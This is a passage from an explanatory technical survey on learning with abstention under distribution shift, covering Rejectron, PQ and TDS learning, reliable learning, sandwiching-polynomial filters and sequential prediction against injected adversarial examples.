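DENT's 59.3% is hardly better than the 58.0% that the same network scores without it. When the attacker could also collect test images and choose the order in which to submit them, DENT fell to 50.3%, below the network alone. TADV still did clearly better than adversarial training without the test batch, which scored 86.6% on the digits and 45.3% on CIFAR-10. Access to the test batch can therefore help a neural network, but a defense that looks strong against older attacks may provide almost no protection against an attack designed for it.

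### Why the theorem still holds

The theorem's limit on errors holds only if f belongs to C and an exact ERM performs every search for disagreements. In the traffic-sign test, a single network replaced this search. It was trained by ordinary methods to tell training images from test images. If that network misses the difference between normal and altered images, the method classifies the altered ones instead of abstaining, and the theorem does not rule this out.

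The limit on rejection also requires a small VC dimension d and large samples. With 60,000 training examples and 60,000 test examples, the transductive bound is below 100% only if d is less than about 1,800, and below 10% only if d is at most 17. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound on rejection for a large neural network at this sample size.

Even for a simple class, the guarantee would not cover the brightened signs, because it limits only the rejection of images drawn from P, and P contained no brightened ones. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, an earlier version of the study. They add that small perturbations can be more subtle in practice than arbitrary ones, even though arbitrary ones seem harder to handle.

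The simplified method rejects images because they look new, even if the classifier labels them correctly. The full Rejectron would reject brightened signs only if it found another classifier that fits the training data but labels many of the signs differently from the original. If the class of allowed classifiers is small enough, it might find no such classifier and keep the signs.

### Running several rounds

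Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) wrote in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* that most of the ideas behind PQ learning had not yet been tried on real data. They adapted Rejectron to neural networks and decision trees, and kept its repeated search for disagreement. In each round, they trained a new classifier to match the training labels and to disagree with the original classifier on the remaining test examples, then removed the examples on which the two disagreed.

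With more than two classes, the new classifier learns to avoid the original label and spread its probability evenly over the others, because there is no single opposite label to train on. Each of the m test examples has weight 1/(m + 1), so disagreeing on all of them counts for less than getting one more training example right. This serves the same purpose as Rejectron's weight of n + 1 on training examples.

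They tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs in the same ten classes that differs subtly because of how it was collected. The networks disagreed more often on CIFAR-10.1 than on fresh photographs from CIFAR-10. With more rounds, accuracy rose on the images where all the networks still agreed, which suggests that the early rounds tended to remove images the original classifier had mislabeled. This is direct evidence that disagreement can identify mistakes in practice, though each run used only 50 test images.

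The experiment also confirmed that very flexible classes are dangerous. Networks trained for too long learned to disagree on nearly all the test images, including those from the original distribution, which would make Rejectron reject almost everything. To prevent this, Ginsberg and colleagues stop training if accuracy on held-out training data drops by more than 5%. This rule has no theoretical guarantee, but it limits the networks much as a small VC dimension would.

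They mainly use the method to decide whether a whole test set has shifted. They compare the amount of disagreement with what is normal for fresh training data, using a threshold that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. With only ten unlabeled tissue images from a different hospital, the test detected the shift in 97% of trials, compared with 42% for the best alternative. For ten heart-disease records from other health systems, the figures were 45% and 15%. A hospital can stop using a model after such an alarm, but the test doesn't identify which patients the model can still classify.

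### Better confidence scores

Other researchers have continued to improve selectors that don't use the test batch. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Let p_c(x) be the density of inputs that the classifier labels correctly, and p_w(x) the density of those it labels wrongly. By the lemma, among selectors that reject the same share of correct answers, the one that accepts the fewest wrong answers keeps the inputs with the highest ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x).

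The true densities are unknown, so Heng and Soh estimate the ratio from training examples. One of their scores compares an input's distance to the nearest correctly classified training examples with its distance to the nearest misclassified ones. They also combine such distances with the classifier's confidence. On image and language tasks with covariate shift, such as a change from photographs to paintings of cats, their methods consistently outperformed earlier selectors.

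These results concern natural shifts, where past mistakes predict future ones reasonably well. If an adversary fills the test set with copies of one mistake, p_w is concentrated on that image, and the ideal ratio would reject it. But Heng and Soh's estimate comes from the training examples and doesn't change with the test set, so if their method accepts the image once, it accepts every copy, as SelectiveNet did. Heng and Soh also aim to answer as many test inputs as possible at a given error rate, while PQ learning limits rejection only on P.

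### Handing control to an expert

*Learning When to Stop* tests an approximation of SeqRejectron on five simulated control tasks and games. The learner sees 30 labeled demonstrations from the training environment and unlabeled ones from a changed environment. It acts until a validator disagrees strongly enough, and then an expert takes over. The operator sets the disagreement threshold using only the training environment, so that the expert should take over in at most 5% of episodes there.

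The table shows how much of the gap between the learner acting alone and the expert this closed in the changed environment.

| Task | Change | Gap closed | Handovers in training environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

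Calling the expert at the start of a random 5% of episodes would close only about 5% of the gap. But much of the improvement comes from the expert's skill. The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the learner stops in the changed environment, so it may stop in nearly every episode after a large change.

Unlabeled test data clearly helped on the walker task. Validators trained to disagree with the learner on the test demonstrations closed 51% of the gap, while validators trained only on resampled training data closed 16%. The procedure for choosing among validators mattered less. On the pendulum task, with handovers in 5% of training episodes, it closed 99.8% of the gap, compared with 73% for choosing validators at random. On the other four tasks, the difference was within the noise.

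The method helped much less when the change didn't lead the learner into unfamiliar situations. It closed 11–14% of the gap when the walker's torque was cut only to 60% or when wind was added. It closed none of the gap after a single shove at the start of an episode, because the situations that followed looked like those in training.

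## Can such learners run efficiently?

Such learners probably cannot run efficiently, even for very simple classes, if they must handle every training distribution P. If they can assume that P is Gaussian or similarly well behaved, many classes become tractable, at least in theory.

The bounds so far are on the number of examples, not computing time. Let b be the number of input features. An algorithm is efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in b, 1/ε and 1/δ. Both Rejectron and the learner by Kalai and Kanade, which has a fixed penalty for abstention, need an ERM that finds the best fit even when no perfect fit exists, which is intractable even for halfspaces. According to Goel and colleagues, every PQ learner for halfspaces known before 2024 took time exponential in some power of b, even with Gaussian training inputs.

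### Avoiding one kind of error

Kalai and Kanade showed that a PQ learner needs only a reliable agnostic learner, which is a weaker requirement than an ERM. Kalai, Kanade and Mansour defined reliable agnostic learning in 2012 for tasks where one kind of error is much worse than the other.

A spam filter, for example, should almost never block a genuine message. Let the label 1 mean "block". The labels may be noisy, and C need not contain a perfect filter. A positive reliable learner must return a classifier that meets two conditions:

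- It wrongly outputs 1 on at most a share ε of the examples.
- It wrongly outputs 0 at most ε more often than the best classifier in C that never wrongly outputs 1.

A negative reliable learner does the same with 0 and 1 swapped, and reliable learning of C requires both kinds of learner. Training and test inputs come from the same distribution. In contrast, Rivest and Sloan's "reliable" learner had to avoid both kinds of error and could abstain.

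### Slice-and-Dice

Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, uses reliable learners to decide what to reject.

1. Train an ordinary classifier h on the labeled examples from P, and take only the inputs that h labels 0.
2. Build a dataset from these inputs. Half come from P, with their true labels, and half come from Q, all with the label 1.
3. Run the positive reliable learner on this dataset, and reject every input in the slice to which the resulting classifier gives the label 1.
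4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the inputs from Q that remain. Stop when a new classifier outputs 1 on less than a share ε/2 of them, or when they make up less than ε of Q.
5. Do the same for the inputs that h labels 1, with the labels exchanged.

The only wrong labels in the dataset are the 1s on inputs from Q that f labels 0. So f never wrongly outputs 1 on this dataset. The reliable learner has to do almost as well as f, so its classifier must output 1 on nearly as much of the remaining part of Q as f does. If the classifier outputs 1 on almost none of that part, then f also outputs 1 on almost none of it, and h is right to label almost all of these inputs 0.

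The rounds reject little of P because each new classifier rarely outputs 1 where the true label is 0. They may also reject inputs from P that h labels 0 and f labels 1, but h rarely makes such mistakes. Each slice takes at most (2/ε) · ln(1/ε) rounds, since every round except the last removes at least a fraction ε/2 of what remains of Q. For ε = 5%, this is about 120 rounds, and each classifier may wrongly output 1 on only about 0.02% of its dataset.

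Rejectron doesn't divide the inputs by the label that h gives them, so its flipped labels include both wrong 0s and wrong 1s. This is why it needs an ERM. In practice, one can approximate a reliable learner by using a standard training method and giving the examples labeled 0 much more weight.

### From PQ learning back to reliable learning

We can also use a PQ learner as a reliable learner. Suppose we have a noisy dataset and want a classifier that almost never wrongly outputs 1. We give the PQ learner the examples labeled 0 as training data and the inputs of the examples labeled 1 as unlabeled test data.

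Let g be the best classifier in C that never wrongly outputs 1. It labels all the training data 0, so the PQ learner's guarantee holds with g as the target function, even though we don't know g. We then turn every rejection into a 1. The PQ learner rejects few of the examples labeled 0, and it mislabels few of them if we mix some training inputs into its test data, so the final classifier outputs 1 on few of them. On the examples labeled 1, it outputs 0 only where g does, apart from a few errors. These two properties are what positive reliable learning requires.

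PQ learning and reliable learning are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors. If a class has no efficient reliable learner, choosing regions differently cannot make PQ learning efficient for it.

### Between ordinary and agnostic learning

Reliable learning is at least as hard as ordinary learning with perfect labels, and no harder than agnostic learning. Kalai and Kanade give evidence that it differs in difficulty from both.

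A parity function uses some of the b bits of its input and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Suppose the training data give 1100 the label 1 and 0110 the label 0. Adding the two inputs bit by bit, without carrying, gives 1010, and every parity function that fits the data must label it 1. Parity functions that fit the data disagree on 0001, so the learner abstains on it. In general, the learner uses Gaussian elimination to find a parity function that fits the data, and answers only on inputs that are such sums of training inputs.

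All its answers are correct, and it rejects little of P. For any input outside these sums, half of the parity functions that fit the data output 0 and half output 1. If such inputs were common under P, some function that fits the training data would have a large error on P, which is unlikely with enough data. The learner doesn't need to see the test inputs. With noisy labels, however, nobody knows an efficient way to learn parity functions, and several cryptographic systems rely on the difficulty of this problem. PQ learning thus appears to be easier than agnostic learning.

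PQ learning also appears to be harder than ordinary learning. A conjunction outputs 1 if every feature in a particular set is present, and it is easy to learn from perfect labels. A DNF formula is an "or" of several conjunctions, such as "fever and cough, or rash and headache". An efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would show that DNF formulas are efficiently learnable, which Valiant posed as a question in 1984 and which was still open in May 2026.

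To see why, suppose a formula is an OR of s conjunctions. Each conjunction outputs 0 wherever the formula does, and at least one outputs 1 on at least 1/s of the inputs that the formula labels 1. A positive reliable learner for conjunctions must therefore find a classifier that almost never wrongly outputs 1 and that correctly outputs 1 on about as many of those inputs. If the two labels are about equally common, this classifier is slightly better than guessing, and boosting can combine many such classifiers into an accurate one.

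### Refusing the whole test set

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) proposed a model with coarser abstention. A TDS learner receives the same data as a PQ learner, but it either accepts the test set and returns a classifier with error at most ε on all of Q, or refuses the entire test set. It must accept with high probability if Q equals P, but may refuse if Q differs from P even slightly.

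Any PQ learner can be turned into a TDS learner. The TDS learner runs the PQ learner and estimates what share of Q the PQ learner rejects. If that share is well above ε, Q cannot equal P, so the TDS learner refuses. Otherwise it answers on every input, and the inputs the PQ learner rejected add only a little to the test error.

A TDS learner can't efficiently check whether P and Q are equal, since this generally takes a number of examples exponential in b. TDS learning can also be much harder than ordinary learning, for example with monotone functions, whose output never drops from 1 to 0 when an input bit changes from 0 to 1. When P is uniform on bit strings and the target error is fixed, ordinary learning of these functions takes time 2 to a power of about √b, but Klivans and colleagues proved that every TDS learner needs time 2 to a power proportional to b.

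### Turning a refusal into regions

A TDS learner's refusal doesn't show which test inputs are unfamiliar. But *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* proved in May 2026 that TDS and PQ learning are equally hard, up to polynomial factors, if the learner must work for every P. Its reduction builds a PQ learner by using a TDS learner repeatedly.

If the TDS learner accepts, the PQ learner can use its classifier and reject nothing. If it refuses, we can use its behavior to tell P from Q. Suppose it takes 1,000 test inputs and accepts with probability 99% if they all come from P, but only 49% if they all come from Q. If we replace the inputs from P with inputs from Q one at a time, the probability falls by 50 percentage points over 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.05 points or more. With suitable choices for the other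 999 inputs, the TDS learner becomes a test for a single input and accepts slightly more often if that input comes from P.

Boosting can usually strengthen such a weak test, but a standard method like AdaBoost might fail here. AdaBoost gives more weight to the inputs that the test gets wrong and looks for a new test under the changed weights. If the TDS learner accepts under those weights, it returns a classifier that is accurate for the reweighted version of Q but perhaps not for Q itself, and boosting cannot continue without a new test.

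The reduction instead adapts martingale boosting, which Long and Servedio introduced in 2005. Each input passes through a grid of nodes, one level at a time. At each node, the algorithm runs the TDS learner on the parts of P and Q that reach it. If the TDS learner refuses, the resulting weak test sends each input to the right on the next level if it looks more like P, or to the left if it looks more like Q. Each test is only slightly better than random guessing, but over many levels inputs from P drift to the right and inputs from Q to the left.

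An input stops when it reaches a node of one of these kinds:

- If the TDS learner accepts at the node, the PQ learner uses the classifier it returned there.
- If almost nothing from P reaches the node, the PQ learner rejects the input.
- If almost nothing from Q reaches the node, the PQ learner outputs 1, since even wrong answers there hardly raise the test error.

At the last level, almost nothing from P reaches the left half and almost nothing from Q reaches the right half, so the last two rules cover all the remaining nodes. The TDS learner's classifiers are accurate on actual parts of Q, so their total error on Q is small. The final test error and the rejection rate on P are both of order ε. With noisy labels, a similar reduction gives a test error of order λ/r at rejection rate r, which is the best possible order.

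The method runs in polynomial time but is far from practical. The number of levels is proportional to m² · log(1/ε), where m is the number of examples the TDS learner uses. If the constant were 1, then m = 1,000 and ε = 5% would give about three million levels and more than four trillion nodes. Labeling a single new input could require calling the TDS learner at every level.

The main consequence is that TDS learning is hard for conjunctions and halfspaces, because PQ learning is. A TDS learner for halfspaces that works for every P and reaches error ε could learn intersections of about 1/ε halfspaces from perfect labels. Researchers don't know how to do this efficiently even for two halfspaces. Requiring a margin between the classes wouldn't help, because conjunctions of bits already have one.

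The proof doesn't cover learners designed for one particular P. The reduction runs the TDS learner on pieces of P, and a learner that relies on Gaussian inputs may fail on a piece of a Gaussian. Whether the two models are also equivalent for a fixed P is an open question.

### Asking for labels

The same paper shows that halfspaces can be learned efficiently for every P if the learner may request labels. The learner makes all its requests before seeing the test set, and it may request the label of any input, including ones it has made up. For a halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin, the method works as follows.

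1. Request labels for many random Gaussian points. Move each point labeled 0 to the opposite side of the origin, so that all the points lie on the positive side of the boundary. Their average then gives the approximate direction perpendicular to the boundary.
2. Answer only on inputs far enough from the estimated boundary that the remaining error in its direction can't change the label.
3. Set these inputs aside and repeat with the training inputs that are left, until they make up at most a share ε/2 of the original training inputs.

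Nearly all inputs drawn from P may lie very close to the boundary, and the learner would then answer on almost none of them in step 2. So before each round, the learner applies a Forster transform, a linear change of coordinates that spreads the remaining training inputs about evenly in all directions. If too many of them lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, it works within that subspace. After the transform and rescaling to length 1, at least a 1/(4b) fraction of the inputs lie at least 1/(2√b) from the boundary, wherever the boundary is. Each round therefore removes a predictable share of the inputs, and 4b · ln(2/ε) rounds are enough. For ten features and ε = 5%, that is at most 148 rounds.

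With high probability, the learner makes no errors on the inputs it answers and rejects at most a fraction ε of P. It fixes its selective classifier without seeing any test input, so it meets Rivest and Sloan's strict standard. Hopkins and colleagues had proved exponential lower bounds for this kind of learning even when the learner can request labels, but their bounds cover only requests within a bounded ball. This learner may request labels for points anywhere in space. But it needs someone who can label random points, and a doctor, for example, can't say which disease a random array of pixels shows.

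### When P is well behaved

The hardness results also do not apply if P is a known distribution, such as a Gaussian or the uniform distribution on b-bit strings, even if Q is arbitrary.

Halfspaces through the origin are then easy, because the learner only has to reject the thin wedge where the remaining candidates disagree. If the boundary can lie anywhere, the training data may contain almost no information about it. Suppose f outputs 1 only where the first feature exceeds 10. A Gaussian input practically never has such a large first feature, so all the training labels are 0, and an adversary can set the first feature of every test input to 11. Because the learner doesn't know in which direction the label changes, Goel and colleagues reject test inputs until those that remain are about as concentrated as a Gaussian in every direction. For perfect labels, the running time is b to a power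 of order log(1/ε).

This is probably close to the best possible. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) cites a nearly matching lower bound that holds even for TDS learning with perfect labels. The bound applies only to algorithms that use the data through approximate averages, as gradient descent does, and only when b is not too large compared with 1/ε. With noisy labels, the best known TDS learner takes time b to a power of about 1/ε², and Stavropoulos proves that the exponent must be at least of order 1/ε under a stricter measure of error.

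### Sandwiching polynomials

For richer classes, the known methods approximate f by polynomials. A polynomial of degree k in b features has on the order of bᵏ coefficients, and a learner can fit one to data in roughly that time, so a lower degree makes the learner faster.

A good approximation under P is not enough, because it may be poor wherever Q puts its inputs. The methods therefore use a pair of sandwiching polynomials, p_down and p_up, with

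p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every input x,

and a small average gap p_up − p_down under P. The inequalities also hold at inputs that P never produces.

For example, let f be the conjunction of 20 bits, with P uniform. The exact polynomial for f is the product of all 20 bits, which has degree 20. The product of the first ten bits is always at least f, and the constant polynomial 0 is always at most f. The gap between these two polynomials is 1 when the first ten bits are all 1 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. A pair of degree 10 is therefore enough for an accuracy of 0.1%.

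Klivans and colleagues' general TDS learner computes the average of every product of up to k features on the test set. If any average differs noticeably from its value under P, the learner rejects the test set. Otherwise, the squared difference between any two suitable polynomials has about the same average under P and Q, so a polynomial that fits the training labels also fits the test labels. But a few distant inputs can change these averages enough to make the learner reject the test set.

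Goel and colleagues remove the distant inputs instead. Their filter searches for a polynomial of degree at most k whose square has a much higher average on the test inputs than under P. If it finds one, there is a threshold that the square exceeds far more often on the test inputs than under P. The filter rejects every test input on which the square exceeds this threshold, then searches again.

Suppose P is a standard Gaussian on a line and an adversary moves a tenth of the test inputs to 10. The square of the polynomial x³ averages 15 under P and more than 100,000 on the test set. Rejecting every input more than 5 from zero removes all the moved inputs and fewer than one in a million of the ordinary ones. If the labels are perfect, the resulting PQ guarantees also hold in the transductive game.

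This approach requires the squared gap between the sandwiching polynomials to have a small average, a condition called L₂ sandwiching. L₁ sandwiching is weaker and requires only the gap itself to have a small average. If the gap is 100 on one input in 100,000 and zero elsewhere, it averages 0.001, but its square averages 0.1. For decision trees with s nodes and uniform bit strings, L₂ sandwiching gives a running time of b to a power of order log(s/ε). For DNF formulas, the best known L₂ pairs have a much higher degree than the best L₁ pairs.

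### Iterative Chow Filtering

*Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) showed that L₁ sandwiching is enough for TDS learning. As before, the learner compares the averages of products of features under P and Q. It also compares the averages of these products multiplied by the output of its classifier h, which are called Chow parameters. It accepts if both sets of averages are nearly equal under P and Q.

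A PQ learner can't require this. In the earlier example with P uniform between −1 and 1 and Q uniform between 0 and 1, a learner that rejects little of P must accept nearly all of Q. If h outputs 1 on inputs of at least 0 and 0 on the rest, its average output is 1/2 under P but about 1 on the accepted test inputs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore require only that the averages on the accepted test inputs be at most R times those under P. In this example, R = 2 is enough.

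Their learner first fits h to the training data by polynomial regression. Like Slice-and-Dice, it then handles the inputs that h labels 1 separately from those it labels 0. It filters each group as follows.

1. Search for a polynomial p of degree at most k and a label for which the average of p, counting only inputs to which h gives that label, is much more than R times as high on the accepted test inputs as the average of |p| under P.
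2. If there is none, stop.
3. Otherwise find a threshold such that inputs with this label and |p(x)| above the threshold are at least R times as common among the test inputs as under P. Reject them all and return to step 1.

Everything the filter rejects is at least R times as common in the test data as in P, so the filter rejects at most about 1/R of P. To limit this rejection rate to r, the learner sets R to about 1/r.

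The sandwiching polynomials explain why few errors remain. Suppose the labels are perfect, and consider the inputs where h outputs 1 and f outputs 0. At these inputs 1 − f is 1, and 1 − p_down is at least as large, so the average of 1 − p_down over accepted test inputs that h labels 1 is an upper limit on this kind of error. The filter ensures that this average is at most about R times the same average under P. Under P, it is at most the share of such errors plus the average gap γ. The argument for the other kind of error uses p_up in the same way. Together they give

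test error ≤ R · (error of h on P + 2γ),

apart from a small term for sampling. For example, if the learner may reject 10% of P, h has an error of 0.1% on P and γ is 0.05%, the test error is at most about 2%. The learner never has to find p_down or p_up, because the filter controls any fixed pair of low-degree polynomials with high probability. The argument uses only the average gap, so L₁ sandwiching is enough.

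The table shows how this changes the running time of PQ learning for a fixed error and rejection rate. It omits constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents where a larger term dominates.

| Class | Training distribution | Before | With Iterative Chow Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNF formulas of size s | Uniform on bit strings | b^(√s) | b^(log² s) |
| Circuits of size s and constant depth | Uniform on bit strings | b^(√s), for formulas only | b to a power of log s |
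| Threshold functions of degree 2 | Uniform on bit strings | 2^b | Polynomial in b |
| Functions of a constant number of halfspaces | Log-concave, such as Gaussian | No known method | Polynomial in b |

The last entry in the second row means that the exponent is a power of log s that grows with the circuit's depth. A constant-depth circuit has a fixed number of layers of "and", "or" and "not" gates, and a DNF formula is a circuit with two main layers. A degree-2 threshold function outputs 1 where some quadratic polynomial is positive, for instance inside an ellipse.

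For constant-depth circuits, the new running time is similar to that of the classic algorithm by Linial, Mansour and Nisan (1993) for ordinary learning under the uniform distribution. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* had used these circuits as its example of a class with an efficient TDS learner but no known efficient PQ learner. Iterative Chow Filtering, published the same month, gave an efficient PQ learner for them.

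These improvements slow the growth of the running time but don't make the methods usable on ordinary problems. For a DNF formula of size 1,000, √s is about 32 and log₂² s is about 99. At size one million, they are 1,000 and about 400. So if the hidden constants were equal, the new method would be faster only for very large formulas. The polynomial running times also have exponents that depend on the error and rejection rate. For threshold functions of degree 2 with Gaussian inputs, the degree of the sandwiching polynomials grows like 1/(εr)⁸, which is 10¹⁶ when both rates are 10%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave open whether efficient PQ learning needs sandwiching polynomials at all.

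## What if test examples arrive one at a time?

Rejectron compares the whole test batch with the training data before it answers anything. A learner that must answer each example as it arrives has no batch to compare, so it can't detect in advance that an adversary is concentrating examples in one region. It can still do well if it learns the true label after every answer, because the adversary then gains nothing by repeating an example the learner got wrong.

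### Learners that may say "I don't know"

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, studied a learner that receives inputs from an adversary one by one. For each input, it either gives an answer or says "I don't know", in which case it is told the answer. Except with a small overall probability of failure, every answer it gives must be accurate, and there must be a fixed limit on how many times it says "I don't know". They developed the model for programs that learn by acting, which can decide what to try next by recognizing which outcomes they can't predict.

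The learner can choose to answer only when all the remaining candidates in the class agree. Each "I don't know" brings a label that eliminates at least one candidate, so if the class contains N candidates, the learner says it at most N − 1 times.

For some simple classes, this limit is unavoidable. Let the candidates be the intervals from 0 to a, where a is a whole number from 0 to 1,023. The adversary presents 1,023, then 1,022, and so on down to 1, and the label is always 0. Each time, exactly one remaining candidate gives the label 1, so the learner can't be certain and says "I don't know" for all 1,023 examples.

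Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010), showed that permitting even one mistake greatly reduces the number of "I don't know" answers. Their learner counts how many candidates give each label. If the smaller group has at least √N members, here 32, it says "I don't know", and otherwise it answers with the majority. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least 32 candidates, so there are at most 32 before the first mistake. A mistake leaves fewer than 32 candidates, and the learner then says "I don't know" whenever they disagree, eliminating at least one each time. The total number of "I don't know" answers is below 64, and adjusting the threshold as it goes lowers this to about 45.

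The same number is the answer to a well-known puzzle about how many drops it takes to find the highest safe floor of a 1,024-story building with only two eggs. With k mistakes allowed, the general limit is (k + 1) · N^(1/(k + 1)). With ten mistakes allowed, the learner can always follow the majority and never needs to say "I don't know".

All these limits depend on N, and they disappear if a can be any real number. As with thresholds, the adversary can then keep presenting the midpoint of the remaining range, so mistakes and abstentions can total T over T rounds, no matter how often the learner abstains.

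### Charging only for honest examples

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* by mixing the adversary's examples with non-adversarial ones. The adversary first fixes a distribution P and a labeling rule f in C. Each of the T rounds then has four steps.

1. The adversary decides whether to inject an example, before seeing any honest draw for that round.
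2. The learner receives either the injected input or a fresh draw from P, and isn't told which.
3. The learner answers 0 or 1, or abstains.
4. The learner sees the true label, which is f(x) even for an injected input x.

The learner's loss is the number of mistakes across all rounds plus the number of abstentions on honest examples. As in the batch setting, abstaining on injected examples adds nothing to the loss, so the adversary may inject any number of them.

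A PQ learner starts with clean labeled examples from P and a large unlabeled test sample, and it never sees a test label. A sequential learner has only the earlier rounds to learn from. Edelman and Goel (2026) point out in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that this history may contain adversarial examples, and that the learner must use it to judge one new input at a time. However, the sequential learner receives the correct label after every round.

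Such labels are available in some applications. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a processor that guesses which branch a program will take and starts working on it early. The correct branch soon becomes known whether or not the processor guesses. A wrong guess wastes work, so the processor can abstain and wait instead.

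### Thresholds and intervals

Suppose C contains the thresholds on a line. The learner answers if all thresholds that fit the earlier labels agree on the new example, and otherwise abstains. It never makes a mistake, and it abstains only in the gap between the highest point labeled 0 and the lowest point labeled 1.

The adversary can inject points into this gap, but they only make it smaller. The nth honest example can fall in the gap only if it is closer to the true cut than every earlier honest example on its side. At most two of the n honest examples are the closest on their side, and each of the n is equally likely to come last, so the probability that the nth falls in the gap is at most 2/n. Summing this bound over 1,000 honest examples gives at most about 15 expected abstentions on them.

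For intervals, a learner following the same rule would abstain on every new point until it saw a label of 1. Goel and colleagues instead have the learner give a new point the label its two neighbors share and abstain only when their labels differ. If the ends of the line count as labeled 0, the learner makes at most one mistake, because that mistake shows where the interval is. The interval has two ends, so the expected number of honest abstentions is at most twice that for a threshold, or about 30 in 1,000.

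In the batch version of the interval problem, the learner had to tolerate up to 18 mistakes on 1,000 test examples. When the examples arrive one at a time, an adversary who finds the hidden interval can exploit it only once.

The rule that requires all candidates to agree works for a class C if its star number s is finite, and the learner then abstains on at most order s · log T honest examples. The star number is the largest number of points for which C contains a classifier h₀ and, for each point, another classifier that differs from h₀ at that point and at none of the others. Thresholds have star number 2, but intervals have infinite star number, since a small enough interval can contain any one of the points without the others.

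### When the learner knows P

For a general class, the learner needs to measure how much uncertainty remains. Goel and colleagues use the probability ρₖ that the remaining candidates can label k fresh draws from P in every possible way. For k = 1, this is the probability that the candidates disagree on an ordinary input.

The learner starts with k = d. For each input, it calculates what ρₖ would become under each of the two labels. If both values are at least 60% of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise, it picks the label with the larger value, so a mistake cuts ρₖ by at least 40%. Once ρₖ falls to T⁻ᵏ, the learner moves on to k − 1. It makes on the order of d² log T mistakes and is expected to abstain on at most 6d honest examples.

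Blanchard and colleagues removed a factor of d from both limits by combining all the levels in a single number,

Θ = 1 + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + ... + βᵈρ_d.

The learner abstains if both labels would leave more than three quarters of Θ, and otherwise predicts the label that would leave more. Each mistake multiplies Θ by at most 3/4. Since Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ and never falls below 1, the learner makes at most d · ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes.

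The learner rarely abstains on honest examples. If k points can take every labeling whichever label x receives, then x and those k points can together take every labeling. So when both labels leave Θ large, x must belong to unusually many such sets of k + 1 points. A draw from P does so with probability at most 2/β. With β = T, the learner is expected to abstain on at most two honest examples, however long the sequence. For d = 10 and a million rounds, it makes at most about 480 mistakes. The 2023 bounds are about 1,400 mistakes and 60 abstentions.

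Thresholds illustrate the rule. Let P be uniform between 0 and 1, with T = β = 1,000. Then Θ is 1 + 1,000g, where g is the length of the gap that may contain the cut. Suppose the adversary always presents the midpoint of the gap and every prediction is wrong, so each mistake halves g. After ten mistakes, g is 1/1,024, and either label would leave more than three quarters of Θ. From then on, the learner abstains at every midpoint without penalty. An honest example falls in a gap this small less than once per 1,000 rounds on average.

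This learner updates its candidates only after a mistake, so it also works if nobody reveals the label when it abstains. But it requires very detailed knowledge of P. Edelman and Goel note that estimating the necessary probabilities from samples in the obvious way would take a number of examples that grows like T to a power of order d.

### Why an unknown P costs so much more

A learner that doesn't know P could try to estimate ρ₁ by removing each earlier example in turn and checking whether the others determine its label. An adversary can defeat this by injecting a thousand copies of one example. The other copies determine the label of any copy removed, so the estimate falls toward zero even though P and the remaining candidates haven't changed.

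In 2023, Goel and colleagues could handle an unknown P only for classes of VC dimension 1 and for axis-aligned rectangles. Their methods had a total loss of order √T, ignoring a logarithmic factor and the dependence on dimension. Edelman and Goel proved that no learner can do better than order √T in general, even for VC dimension 1.

The proof uses a tree in which every node has many children. Each classifier labels the nodes on one path from the root as 1 and all others as 0. For T = 10,000, each node has 100 children and the rounds form 100 blocks. In each block, the learner sees random children of one node on the true path, and only one of these children is labeled 1. One randomly chosen block consists of honest examples, and the adversary injects the examples in the other blocks.

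In each block, the learner sees a new child in about 44 rounds on average while it still doesn't know which child is on the path. If it answers, it is wrong with probability at least 1/100. If it abstains, there is a 1/100 chance that the block is the honest one and the abstention counts. Over 100 blocks, its expected loss is therefore at least about 44. A learner that knew P would recognize the honest block and could abstain in all the others without loss.

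Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first method that works for every class of finite VC dimension d. Its total loss over T rounds is of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on d. The method works against an oblivious adversary, who must choose all injected examples and their positions in advance. In November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues lowered the total loss to order √(dT) and proved that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The loss per round is then of order √(d/T), which matches the batch rate √(d/n).

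Their learner replaces the probabilities in Θ with a weighted count of free sets. A set of past examples is free if the labels of all other past examples still allow every labeling of the set. Each free set of k examples adds βᵏ to the total, so the empty set adds 1. Injected copies can't dilute the total because the learner doesn't divide by the length of the history. The learner then applies the same three-quarters rule.

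For intervals, suppose that the n examples so far are at different points and all have the label 0. Each is free on its own, since a tiny interval could contain just that point, so the total is about 1 + βn. A new example with the label 1 would locate the interval and lower the total to about 1 + 3β. With β = 0.014, a suitable value for T = 10,000, the learner abstains on roughly the first 30 examples. After that, a mistake would lower the total by at least a quarter, so the learner answers 0.

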